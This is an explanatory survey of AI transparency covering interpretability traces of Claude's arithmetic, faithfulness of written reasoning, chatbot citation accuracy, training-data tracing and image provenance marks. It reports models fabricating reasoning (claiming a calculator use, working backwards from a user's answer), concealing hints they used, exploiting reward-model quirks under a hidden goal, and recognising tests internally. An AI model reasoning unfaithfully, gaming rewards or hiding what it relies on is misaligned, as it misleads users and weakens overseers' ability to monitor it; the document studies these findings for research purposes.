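If the "6 plus 9" feature has an activity of 4 and a weight of 0.5 on "sum ends in 5", it contributes 2 to that feature. The arrows into a feature add up to its total input. The contributions in Amsterdam's model also added up, but they described the model itself, whereas these describe an imitation of the language model. A raw graph can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt. Software removes about nine-tenths of the nodes, which reduces the amount of behaviour explained by about a fifth, and researchers sort the remaining nodes into groups by hand.

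Since the graph describes an imitation of the model, they then test it on the original by reversing the activity of a group of features and seeing what changes. Reversing the "ends in 6" features weakened the last-digit path but left the size path mostly intact. The model then answered 98 with high confidence, as if it had kept its estimate in the nineties but taken the last digit from 9 + 9. Suppressing the features for approximate size weakened the size path and did not affect the last-digit path.

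The answer 98 doesn't by itself show which of the two methods the model used, because a pupil who misread 36 as 39 would also get 98 by carrying. The better evidence is that each path kept working when the researchers suppressed the other. The finer details are less certain. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, since 6 plus 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues advise treating such numerology with caution.

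The "6 plus 9" feature was also active in texts that contain no visible sum. In a list of academic references, it was active when the model predicted the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Counting from 1959, the year before the journal's founding, volume 36 falls in 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed to 1998. This is probably the most persuasive of the tests, because the feature had the same function in a setting that the researchers had not designed for it.

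### What the traces miss

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They call their published cases a biased sample of successes and say that even these capture only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

Some of the failures are systematic. The graphs take attention patterns as given, so they can't explain why the model attended to particular parts of the text. When a multiple-choice question asked when the Second World War ended, the model correctly picked option B, 1945. The graph shows that it did so because B had already been marked as the correct option, but not how the model identified B as correct. When a request for malware was written in scrambled letters, nearly every node on the scrambled text was an error node, which nobody can interpret. The graphs also leave out inactive features, though a feature's inactivity can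 be the whole explanation. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that make it decline to answer, and familiar names suppress them. To learn why it invented a fact about someone, a researcher would have to find out why those features were inactive.

A replacement model can also produce the right output by a different mechanism from the original model's. Anthropic's team predicted the effects of interventions reasonably well a few layers later, but much less well many layers later. They typically intervened at the layer where the effect was largest, which makes the published results look somewhat cleaner than they would have with a fixed layer.

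Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) raise a broader worry in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, named after a 2009 experiment in which standard brain-imaging analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. They cite reports that several interpretability methods, including some that interfere with the network, can give plausible explanations of networks with random weights, as certain heat maps did. They want researchers to test every explanation against explicit alternatives and to state how uncertain it is. The addition study only partly tests its explanation against alternatives. It shows that interfering with features has roughly the predicted effects, but it doesn't specify what a model that carries digits would have done under the same interference.

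### What written reasoning leaves out

The model explained 36 + 59 after giving its answer. Many newer models write out their reasoning first, in a "chain of thought". Because the model reads this text as it composes the answer, one would expect the text to be closer to the real process, and sometimes it is. When Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a problem that needed the square root of 0.64, the trace showed that the model did work from the square root of 64. It still reached the right answer when the user suggested a wrong one.

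The model's reasoning was less honest when it needed the cosine of 23423, which it can't calculate directly. In one case it wrote that it had used a calculator, though it had none. The researchers found no sign of a calculation in the trace, but they allow that they could have missed one. In another case, the user claimed to have worked out by hand that the final answer was 4. The last step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so the model worked backwards, divided 4 by 5, and presented 0.8 as the cosine. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model changed its reasoning to arrive at the new one.

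The model explained itself more accurately in a medical example. It read about a pregnant patient with high blood pressure, headache and pain under the ribs, and proposed asking about visual disturbances because the symptoms suggested pre-eclampsia. The trace showed active features for pre-eclampsia, although the prompt never mentioned it, and when the researchers suppressed them, the model's most likely question was about appetite instead. The stated reason was therefore faithful, at least in outline, though it reads no more convincingly than the model's claim that it carried the 1.

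These are single cases that the researchers picked. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025), also from Anthropic, measured how often models disclose the hints they use. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option or a note that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer. A model that switched to the hinted option when the hint was there had presumably used it, and the researchers checked whether its written reasoning acknowledged this. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so 25% of the time on average, compared with 39% for R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that disclosed it, so the models weren't omitting hints for brevity.

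The researchers also trained models in settings that rewarded following a hint to a wrong answer. The models learned to exploit the hint in more than 99% of cases, but in most of these settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

If a model admits using a hint only 25% of the time, the lack of an admission is nearly worthless as evidence that it didn't use one. Suppose a model uses a hint in 100 of 200 answers, admits it in 25 of those, and never mentions a hint it did not use. A reader who sees an admission can be sure the model used the hint. But of the 175 answers without an admission, 75 (43%) still relied on the hint, only slightly below the 50% she would have assumed before reading anything.

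The experiment may be a harsher test than ordinary use, because a model can copy a hinted answer without writing anything about it. When a problem is too hard to solve without written steps, the model has to write out some of its actual reasoning. That argument somewhat reassured people who monitor models, but newer models have weakened it. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The update also cites OpenAI's own account that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that a reader has a harder time catching problems in it. Neither comparison counts concealed hints, so they can't replace the 25% figure, but they give no reason to think that newer models explain themselves more fully.

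*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), also from Anthropic, describes a method for translating a model's internal state into words. Two copies of a model are trained together. The first turns a list of internal numbers into a description in ordinary language, and the second tries to recover the numbers from that description, which it could not do if the description contained no information about them. In a check on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method found cases in which the model's internal state represented that it was probably being tested, although the model had not written this. Other methods supported the finding.

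The result is a readable account drawn from the model's internals, which seems to suit a lay reader, but the training rewards recovering the numbers and does not explicitly reward faithfulness. Two copies of the same model could, in principle, settle on wording that serves that purpose but misleads a person. This is a good reason to check the descriptions with independent methods, as the researchers do. A reader without those methods can't tell whether a fluent description is faithful.

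### Length and confidence

Users respond to that fluency and to length. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) showed people language models' answers with explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be right. People overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate.

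The added sentences had a likelihood ratio of about 1, so they provided almost no evidence, but people treated them as evidence anyway. This seems worse given the hint experiment, where reasoning that hid something tended to be longer. The two studies used different models and tasks, so nobody has shown that the same texts both conceal more and persuade more, but length is still a poor sign that an explanation is careful.

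A model's internal probabilities contain some information about how likely its answer is to be right. In the same study, rewording the explanations to express doubt where those probabilities were low brought people's confidence closer to the model's and made them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This worked much as the traffic light did for doctors using a chatbot. It didn't show users how the model had reached its answer, but it made the explanations of good answers read differently from those of bad ones. A company could do this for its users, provided it measured the probabilities honestly and was willing to let its product sound unsure.

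### Reading neurons directly

Anthropic designed its 2025 method on the assumption that single neurons are too tangled to interpret. During 2026 several groups argued that they mostly aren't. If those groups are right, researchers can study the model directly, without the imitation and its error nodes.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) reported that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with its neurons as with the features of sparse autoencoders, another kind of trained substitute. In October, Nick Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire and had helped establish the opposite view, made the boldest case for neurons in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. The essay estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open model, roughly 90% of neurons have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs,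 and 2–4% remain unexplained, counting each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had rated about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

Better tools and newer models account for some of that leap, and so does a different idea of what counts as unrelated. Early in training, one neuron detected the letters "iy". It later detected "diy", and eventually also "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might think it responds to unrelated things, but Cammarata sees a single job that expanded during training. He acknowledges that the percentage depends on such judgments and on how much weak activity to include. The 90% figure comes from preliminary audits and is best read as "most".

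*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) supports this with a more careful test. Shone and Dunlap, both at Anthropic, looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model responds to both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, and it adds the word "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though those neurons generally represent related concepts.

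*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on another open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sends each token to a few specialised groups of neurons called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of expert activations raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Given a short written description of a neuron, a judge model predicted with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate it. That is impressive, although the comparison passages were random text, which is easier to rule out than text on a related subject. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated functions.

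A model can be hard to read even if its individual neurons are readable. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to keep the rise in prediction error within that same 2.9%. Larger models need more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rises from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest, while the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5%. If each neuron were described in ten words, an account of one token in the largest model would run to nearly three million words. The study did not test Cammarata's estimate and doesn't refute it. But a person or another AI system has to summarise an account that long, and the summary can leave out the part that mattered.

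### What such analysis can promise

The case for examining a model's internals is strongest when the model has a reason to give a false account. Anthropic researchers trained a model to exploit known quirks in the software that scores its answers during training, and penalised it for mentioning them. One quirk was that the software gave higher scores to poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature for these quirks that was active in all 100 test conversations, but in only 1 of 100 cases when the same text lacked the conversational format. Suppressing it and related features cut the chance that the model would begin such a verse from about 48% to 12%. Asking the model would have revealed none of this, but the researchers already knew about the hidden goal, and an investigator who doesn't know what to look for has a much harder job.

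Reading neurons has practical uses too. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches, but usually worse than classifiers trained for the purpose. Neurons also helped show that most of the "unlearning" methods tested, which developers use to remove hazardous knowledge from a model, appear to hide it instead. A developer who relied on the model's refusal to answer as evidence of removal could therefore sincerely but wrongly tell the public that the knowledge was gone.

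Findings like these show that something is present in a model, but a public assurance usually has to show that the model has no hidden goal or will never act on one. A method that gives insight into a quarter of prompts can't establish that. A nearly complete list of neuron descriptions might come closer, but a rare behaviour could depend on the few per cent of neurons that nobody has explained, or on a combination of neurons that are harmless individually.

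Two of the leading research teams have lowered their ambitions accordingly. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, explains that Google DeepMind's interpretability team has moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to working on problems where it can measure progress. Anthropic's team long aimed to understand fully how networks work, but according to Lindsey it now prioritises research that could help with safety immediately or within 18 months, such as catching misbehaviour that a model's written reasoning doesn't reveal. This is a sensible use of imperfect tools. Renewed optimism about neurons may yet revive the larger aim, but for now these teams promise only to investigate models and offer no guarantees about them.

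Someone who asks a chatbot to explain itself sees none of this work. She can check the sum, or ask again in a new conversation with a different suggested answer to see whether the reasoning changes to fit it. Neither check would show her that the model hadn't carried the 1, because its actual method also gives 95. To find that out, she would need the model's internal numbers and the skill to read them. Anyone with the skill can study open models, as inneratom-ai did. But testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that the public doesn't know whether Goodfire's techniques work on the companies' own models, whose designs are secret. Even the makers have to work at it. Anthropic writes in *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, its plain-language post about the 2025 research, that a model's strategies "arrive inscrutable to us". Assessors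 working inside the companies may be able to examine the models for her. If the chatbot cites a source, she can sometimes check that herself.

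## Tracing a chatbot's answer to sources and training data

A user who wonders where a chatbot's answer came from may want to know which document supports it or which training data shaped it. These can differ, as when a model learns a fact from forum posts during training and later cites a government page for it. Many chatbots now link to documents, but hardly any let users search the training data.

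An AI system's answer can link to a real source that doesn't support it, as a 2026 pilot in Uruguay showed. The Open Knowledge Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that promotes open data, worked with the country's e-government agency to connect an AI assistant to official datasets so that citizens could ask questions in ordinary language and trace the answers to the data. When the team asked about changes in the national energy figures, the assistant's explanation included "climate factors", but the dataset contained no climate data.

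The explanation may have been right, since Uruguay gets much of its electricity from dams and wind. But suppose the assistant correctly reports from the dataset that electricity imports rose one year, then adds that a drought caused the rise. A link to the dataset would support the claim about imports and appear to support the claim about drought, which a reader could check only with rainfall or reservoir records.

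Reviewers who knew the data had to check whether the data supported each answer. The team used real questions from the public to improve the descriptions the assistant uses to identify what each dataset covers, but by June 2026 it had not yet tested the assistant with ordinary users. The World Economic Forum's *How organizations can publish knowledge that AI can use responsibly* (2026) suggests that publishers supply definitions, limitations and test questions along with their data. It also points out that an organisation can be the authority on a statistic but not on its causes.

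### How a chatbot comes to cite a page

*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. A chatbot first decides whether to search the web. If it does, it turns the user's question into one or more short queries, and a search engine returns pages. The chatbot may then search again using what it found. It then writes an answer and attaches links to some of the pages. When ChatGPT searched, it received an average of about 43 links per question and cited roughly 13% of them.

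This process doesn't guarantee that the page cited beside a sentence supports it. The retrieved pages influence what the model writes, but so does its training, and a single sentence can combine a figure from a page with a cause the model learned in training. Amani and colleagues found that the nearest link supported only 30–46% of claims, depending on the chatbot and the setting. Other links in the same answer supported some of the rest. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, another 14–53% of claims had support only in pages that the chatbot had retrieved but not cited, so a reader couldn't check them. At least 15–20% had no support in any retrieved page, and these scored worst for factual accuracy.

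Only 1–2% of the links were invented, a fault for which early chatbots were notorious. A user can discover an invented link by clicking on it. A link to a real page on the right subject is more misleading when the page doesn't support the claim, because the user has to read it to find out.

### How often citations hold up

The most widely seen citations are probably those in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, checked 98,020 claims from overviews on trending searches and found 11.0% unsupported. Of all the claims checked, 7.0% were not mentioned on any cited page, 2.7% were contradicted by a cited page, and cited pages disagreed with one another about 1.4%. The true rate may be lower, since the researchers did not read cited social media pages. If those pages supported every unsupported claim in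 the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%.

In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) found a much worse record on health questions in September 2026. They estimate that the cited pages supported 56.7% of cited statements (interval 45.3 to 68.6), after correcting for errors by the checking software. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The overview said to keep the child awake, but none of the pages it cited gave that advice.

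Xu and colleagues found the best support in the health category, at 94.8%, so the subject can't explain the gap. Agnoli and colleagues point to their harder questions and different checking software. They also used a stricter standard. Xu and colleagues accepted support from any page cited in the overview, while Agnoli and colleagues looked for it in the pages attached to the statement, as a reader does when clicking the link beside a sentence.

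Longer reports with more links are not necessarily better. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models that search the web and write cited reports. For the leading models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a relevant page, but the page supported the claim in only 39–77% of cases. As the limit on searches and other tool calls rose from 2 to 150, this share fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The scoring was strict, since a claim that drew on two sources had to be supported by each one separately, and newer models have replaced those tested. The decline is still worrying, because readers would naturally take a long list of sources as a sign of care.

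Answers can also become more accurate and harder to check at the same time. Oumi, a start-up that develops the checking software Agnoli and colleagues used, analysed 4,326 Google searches on behalf of The New York Times. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, the share of AI Overviews that were correct rose from 85% to 91% when Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. Among the correct overviews, the share that could not be verified from the linked pages rose from 37% to 56%. Overviews that were both correct and verifiable therefore fell from about 54% of the total to 40%. Google says the study has "serious holes".

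Having citations is a poor guide to whether an answer is right. Health overviews with no citations scored about as well on doctors' criteria as those with them (40.4% against 39.2%), and better-supported overviews scored no higher. This is partly because most of the accuracy points they lost were for omissions, which can't be found by checking the sentences that remain. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* likewise found no clear relation between how often six models cited sources and how accurate they were on news, though six is too few to rule one out. Yet *Verified Misguidance* (2026) cites research in which more citations made answers seem more credible, whether or not the citations supported the claims.

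### What people do with sources

Sources can still help people who read them. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had 308 US adults each answer eight factual questions with help from a fictional chatbot called Theta. Theta was right half the time, though participants didn't know this. It gave its answer either alone or with an explanation, three links, or both. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta.

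| Theta's response | When Theta was right | When Theta was wrong | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 |

If trust were well calibrated, participants would agree with right answers much more often than with wrong ones. Those who saw answers without explanations or sources followed the wrong ones more often, probably because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, as good evidence should, but the effect was modest.

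The best format also depends on how accurate the chatbot is. If these rates held for a chatbot that was right 90% of the time, people would answer about 74% of questions correctly with both explanations and sources, and 69% with sources alone. They would get 90% right by accepting every answer. Sources would still help people catch some errors, but people would reject more correct answers than wrong ones.

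Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source. When Theta was wrong and gave sources, participants who opened one answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. More careful participants may have been more likely to click, so opening a source may not explain the whole difference. The links were real, relevant and mostly accurate, which makes the experiment a favourable test of sources.

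Some of Theta's wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One said that more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, then gave figures of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, or roughly half. Participants could have refuted these answers without opening a link, but they agreed with them 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for wrong answers with consistent explanations. Only three explanations had this flaw, and the researchers didn't plant the contradictions, so differences between the questions may account for part of the gap.

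### Matching an answer to training data

Links show what a chatbot found when it searched, but not what it learned in training. The nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) publishes the training data of its OLMo models. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches all 4.6 trillion tokens of this data for passages that match an answer word for word. A search takes about 4.5 seconds on average.

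The tool is fast because Ai2 sorts the data in advance. Suppose the training data consisted only of "the cat sat on the mat". The software lists the text starting from each word, in alphabetical order:

1. cat sat on the mat
2. mat
3. on the mat
4. sat on the mat
5. the cat sat on the mat
6. the mat

To look up "the cat slept", the system finds where the phrase would fit in the list, between entries 5 and 6. One of these two entries must contain the longest match, which here is "the cat". By halving the list at each step, a computer could find the right place among 4.6 trillion entries in about 42 steps.

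OLMoTrace does this from each position in the answer and discards any match that lies inside a longer one. It then keeps the least likely matches, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer, scored by multiplying how common each token is:

score of a match = frequency of first token × frequency of second token × …

A phrase of five common words that each make up 1% of the data scores 1 in 10 billion, while a phrase of two rare names that each appear once per million tokens scores 1 in a trillion. The second phrase therefore ranks as more distinctive, even though it is shorter. For each match, the tool fetches up to ten documents and ranks them by how much their wording overlaps with the question and answer.

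*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives an answer about the singer Celine Dion as an example. The matches include "Charlemagne, Quebec, Canada, Dion began" and "Her career took off when she won the 1988". They break off mid-sentence because the tool matches strings of words rather than facts. A user can open the documents and judge whether they are reliable, but a popular falsehood would produce matches as readily as a fact.

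Liu and colleagues warn that a match is not evidence that a document caused the answer, nor a citation supporting it. A common phrase may appear in thousands of documents, and removing the one shown from the training data might not change the answer. In one of their examples, OLMo solves a competition problem and the tool finds its calculation, which gives 210, word for word in the training data. The match would look the same whether the model remembered that line or learned a general method from many other examples, as Claude seems to have done for adding 36 and 59.

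A document can also shape an answer without matching it. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code in which the researchers had renamed variables and other identifiers. OLMoTrace worked well on very short passages. In longer ones, the new names broke up the matches, and it no longer ranked the true source first. Paraphrasing prose would presumably cause the same problem.

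### Estimating influence

Influence estimation tries to measure cause directly by asking how an answer would change if a certain document had been missing from training. The most reliable way to find out is to train the model again without it, but OLMo's training data contain 3.2 billion documents. Influence functions instead estimate the effect from the finished model:

influence of a document ≈ slope for the answer × curvature correction × slope for the document

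Each slope is a list of how the model's error on that text would change if each parameter changed slightly. If the two lists point in similar directions after the correction, training on the document made the answer more likely. The largest OLMo model the tool covers has 32 billion parameters, so the full lists for all the documents would together contain about 10²⁰ numbers. Liu and colleagues call the method intractable for training data of this size, so they matched words instead.

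For smaller problems, there are approximations that need less computation. *TRAK* (2023) tested one by training an existing language model further on a set of abstracts and identifying facts the model could state only afterwards. The method was then used to look for the abstracts behind each fact. The benchmark counts an abstract as correct if it expresses the same fact, which is easier to check than whether the abstract caused the model to learn that fact. Even a perfect estimate might disappoint a user who wants a single source. If ten thousand documents state a fact, each may have almost no influence, although the model would not know the fact without them.

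### Keeping records before training

Developers can avoid some of this tracing by recording what goes into a model. In *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues proposed that every dataset come with answers to standard questions, much as electronic components come with data sheets. The questions cover the dataset's purpose and contents, how its creators collected and cleaned the data, what it is suitable for and who maintains it.

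Records of this kind are often poor. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2023) audited more than 1,800 text datasets used in AI training. Popular hosting sites omitted the licence for more than 70% of them, and licence error rates exceeded 50%. A developer who trusted those labels could train a commercial model on data whose owner had forbidden commercial use. Hohensinner and colleagues point out that when a model is trained on text from another model whose sources are secret, even its own developer can't trace the inherited material.

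The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Under the European Commission's template, issued in July 2025, providers must name the main public datasets and say whether they used licensed data, users' data or text from other models. They must also list the top 10% of web domains by amount of content collected, with a lighter rule for small companies. A newspaper can check whether its site is listed, but the template doesn't require a list of individual articles. A small site may be missing even if the model trained on it.

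Apart from the EU summaries, developers of closed models disclose little about their training data. Hohensinner and colleagues report that major developers keep the origins of their data secret for commercial reasons. OLMoTrace would work on any model, but it requires all of the model's training data, so a company could trace its chatbot's answers while its users could not. An EU summary can show a user that the company collected text from a website, but not whether that text contributed to the answer she received.

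### Recording what agents do

Provenance can also cover the actions an AI agent takes for its user. Wee (2026) argues in *Trust by design* that marks on images and audio help establish whether a file is authentic, but an organisation also needs to know what an agent did and on whose authority. Wee's example is a workplace assistant that reads an inbox, drafts a reply, schedules a meeting and updates a task list without anyone approving each step.

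Suppose the assistant accepts a meeting that its user wanted to decline. A useful record would include her instruction, the emails the assistant read, the permission that gave it access to her calendar, and each action with its time. She could then see whether she had given it too much freedom, or whether it had misread an email or gone beyond her instructions. The software that carries out the actions should make the record, because the model's own account may be unfaithful. For example, the chat logs that Amani and colleagues collected included searches and retrieved pages that the chatbots' answers never mentioned.

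A complete record of the assistant's work would also contain other people's emails, so someone has to decide who may read it and how long to keep it. The record could prove that the agent accepted the meeting with her permission, but it might not show why it did so. Wee expects the agent's reasons to become harder to reconstruct as agents act more independently.

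## Following an AI-generated image across social networks

A record of an image's origin helps the public most when it stays with the image. Technology companies have built two ways to do this, one that attaches signed information to the file and one that hides a signal in the picture itself. Suppose a man asks ChatGPT for a photograph of a real bridge in his town collapsing into the river, and posts the result on a social network. A woman who drives over the bridge every day sees the post and has to decide whether to believe it. The image had both kinds of mark when he downloaded it, but she may never see either.

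### How Content Credentials work

Content Credentials are the signed information attached to the file. They follow an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose steering committee includes Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to C2PA's explainer, a credential begins with statements about the file, which the standard calls assertions. For the bridge picture, one assertion would be that an AI system generated it. A camera can add the time and place of a photograph, and an editing program can add each change.

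The software then ties these statements to this particular file with a hash, a short number calculated from the file's contents. Here is a toy version for a picture of four pixels, with brightness 120, 64, 200 and 15:

hash = remainder of (1 × 120 + 2 × 64 + 3 × 200 + 4 × 15) ÷ 31 = remainder of 908 ÷ 31 = 9

Brightening the third pixel by one step changes the total to 911 and the hash to 12, so the file no longer matches its record. A forger could easily find another picture with a toy hash of 9, but finding a second file that matches is practically impossible with the 256-bit hashes used in real credentials.

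A forger could still alter the picture, calculate the new hash and write that into the record. The signature prevents this. OpenAI has a private key, a number it keeps secret, and publishes a matching public key. In RSA, one common signature method, the toy keys could be 7 (private) and 3 (public), both used with the number 33:

signing: 9⁷ ÷ 33 leaves a remainder of 15, so the signature is 15

checking: 15³ ÷ 33 leaves a remainder of 9, which matches the hash

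Anyone can run the check, but only someone who knows the private key can sign a different hash. With numbers this small, anyone could work out that the private key is 7, so real keys are hundreds of digits long. A real signature covers both the statements and the picture's hash, so changing either makes the signature invalid.

The check shows that the holder of a certain key signed the file, but not who the holder is. The credential therefore includes a certificate, in which an organisation called a certificate authority confirms that the key belongs to OpenAI. The authority signs the certificate with its own key, and a higher authority may vouch for that key. C2PA (2025) notes that secure websites and signed PDFs use the same technology. Finally, the viewer's software checks whether the signer is on a list of trusted signers. Without such a list, a forger could set up their own authority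 and issue certificates in any name.

If every check succeeds, the woman knows that OpenAI's software signed the statements and that nobody has since changed them or the file. This is enough for her to conclude that the bridge picture is AI-generated, because OpenAI has no obvious reason to claim a real photograph as its own AI's work.

A valid credential on a real photograph wouldn't prove to her that the post was accurate, because provenance, according to C2PA, can't show whether content is "true, accurate or factual". Somebody could post a genuine, camera-signed picture of a different bridge with a false caption. The core standard also doesn't cover the identity of the person behind an image, though extensions to it can. A credential can also miss edits. If someone crops a photograph in a program that ignores Content Credentials and then opens it in one that supports them, the second program's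 signature counts as an implicit endorsement of a crop that neither program recorded.

### A camera that signed a fake

In August 2025 Nikon released software that let its Z6 III camera sign photographs. Within weeks a photographer, Adam Horshack, got the camera to sign pictures it hadn't taken by using the mode that combines several exposures into one. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), he did this first with an image from a camera that had no certificate, and then with a generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane, which he had converted to Nikon's own file format. The key was genuine and the file matched its hash, even though the camera hadn't taken the picture.

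Nikon suspended the service and revoked the certificates it had issued. Revoking a certificate works only if validation tools check for revocation. The available tools did not check by default, so they went on accepting the pug picture. When Horshack turned the check on, the tools rejected it. Owners could also keep signing new pictures as long as they didn't connect their cameras to Nikon's online service.

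Nikon could do little about the tools, which other people maintain. Its decision also hurt honest photographers, because the credentials on their existing pictures no longer counted as proof. Nikon had little choice, since a viewer couldn't have told those pictures from the fakes.

### Invisible watermarks

Content Credentials are information attached to an image, so copying only the pixels leaves them behind. A watermark is harder to lose because it is part of the pixels. Google DeepMind's SynthID watermarks an image by making slight changes that people can't see but a matching detector can find. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues report in *SynthID-Image* (2025) that Google has used it to mark more than ten billion images and video frames.

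The system consists of two neural networks trained together. The encoder adds the mark to a finished picture, and the decoder tries to recognise it. During training, software edits the marked pictures at random, for example by cropping or compressing them, so that the networks settle on a mark that survives such changes. In simplified form, the training has this goal:

minimise, averaged over images and edits: errors on marked images + errors on unmarked images

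on condition that: perceptible difference between original and marked image ≤ ε

A larger ε would make the mark easier to detect but also easier to see. The mark can also contain a message, which lets one system serve many AI models and customers. In the version Google offers to partners, the message is 136 bits long.

The decoder gives each picture a score. To decide whether the score is high enough, the system compares it with the scores of pictures known to have no mark:

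p = (1 + number of unmarked pictures that score at least as high) ÷ (number of unmarked pictures + 1)

If 4 out of 9,999 unmarked pictures score as high as the bridge picture, p is 5 ÷ 10,000, or 0.0005. A system that reports a watermark whenever p is 0.001 or less should falsely flag at most about one in 1,000 unmarked pictures. It can make a similar comparison with marked pictures, and abstain when the score doesn't clearly fit either group.

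Gowal and colleagues tested the partner version on 10,000 images, using 30 common kinds of edit and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. It detected 99.98% of marks after edits of random strength and 99.72% after the most severe ones. The best of the seven rival models detected 90.62% and 83.37%, respectively. These are Google's own figures for everyday edits, and a determined attacker can do more, such as having another AI model redraw the picture. The researchers think perfect security is impossible, so they try to make attacks require substantial resources. EBU (2026), a European Broadcasting Union survey of detectors, reports that SynthID's detector failed to detect the mark in a photograph of a screen showing a Google AI image.

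Even a false alarm rate of one in 1,000 unmarked pictures matters when marked pictures are rare. If 10 of 10,000 pictures have the mark, the detector will flag nearly all of them and about 10 others, so about half its flags will be wrong. If 1,000 of the 10,000 have the mark, it will flag nearly all of them and about 9 others, so more than 99% of its flags will be right.

OpenAI has attached Content Credentials to its images since 2024. In *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), published on 19 May, it announced that it would add SynthID as well, despite its rivalry with Google. It explained that people and platforms can strip the credentials or lose them through uploads, screenshots and changes of format. A watermark survives more of this but contains less information. The two marks on the bridge picture would typically fare as follows:

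| What happens to the picture | Content Credentials | Watermark |
|---|---|---|
| He emails the original file | Survive | Survives |
| A network removes attached information | Lost | Usually survives |
| Someone takes a screenshot | Lost | Usually survives |
| Someone crops it in an ordinary editor | Lost, or no longer match the file | Usually survives |
| Someone photographs it on a screen | Lost | May be lost |

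The C2PA standard also allows software to use a watermark to look up an online copy of an image's credentials when they are missing from the file. This helps only if somebody has stored a copy and the viewer's app is set up to look in the right place.

### What happens after the upload

The woman doesn't have the original file, so she depends on what the social network did with it. The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) describes a test with a video made by Sora, OpenAI's video generator. The reporters confirmed that the file had Content Credentials and posted it to eight platforms with the default settings. All eight removed the credentials. Only YouTube disclosed that the video wasn't real. It did so in a description that viewers had to click to see, which said "Altered or synthetic content" and didn't mention AI.

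One clip isn't enough to measure how often platforms fail to label AI content. But all eight platforms deleted the same data, probably because of how they routinely process uploads. Google, Meta and Microsoft, which own several large platforms, help run the coalition behind the standard.

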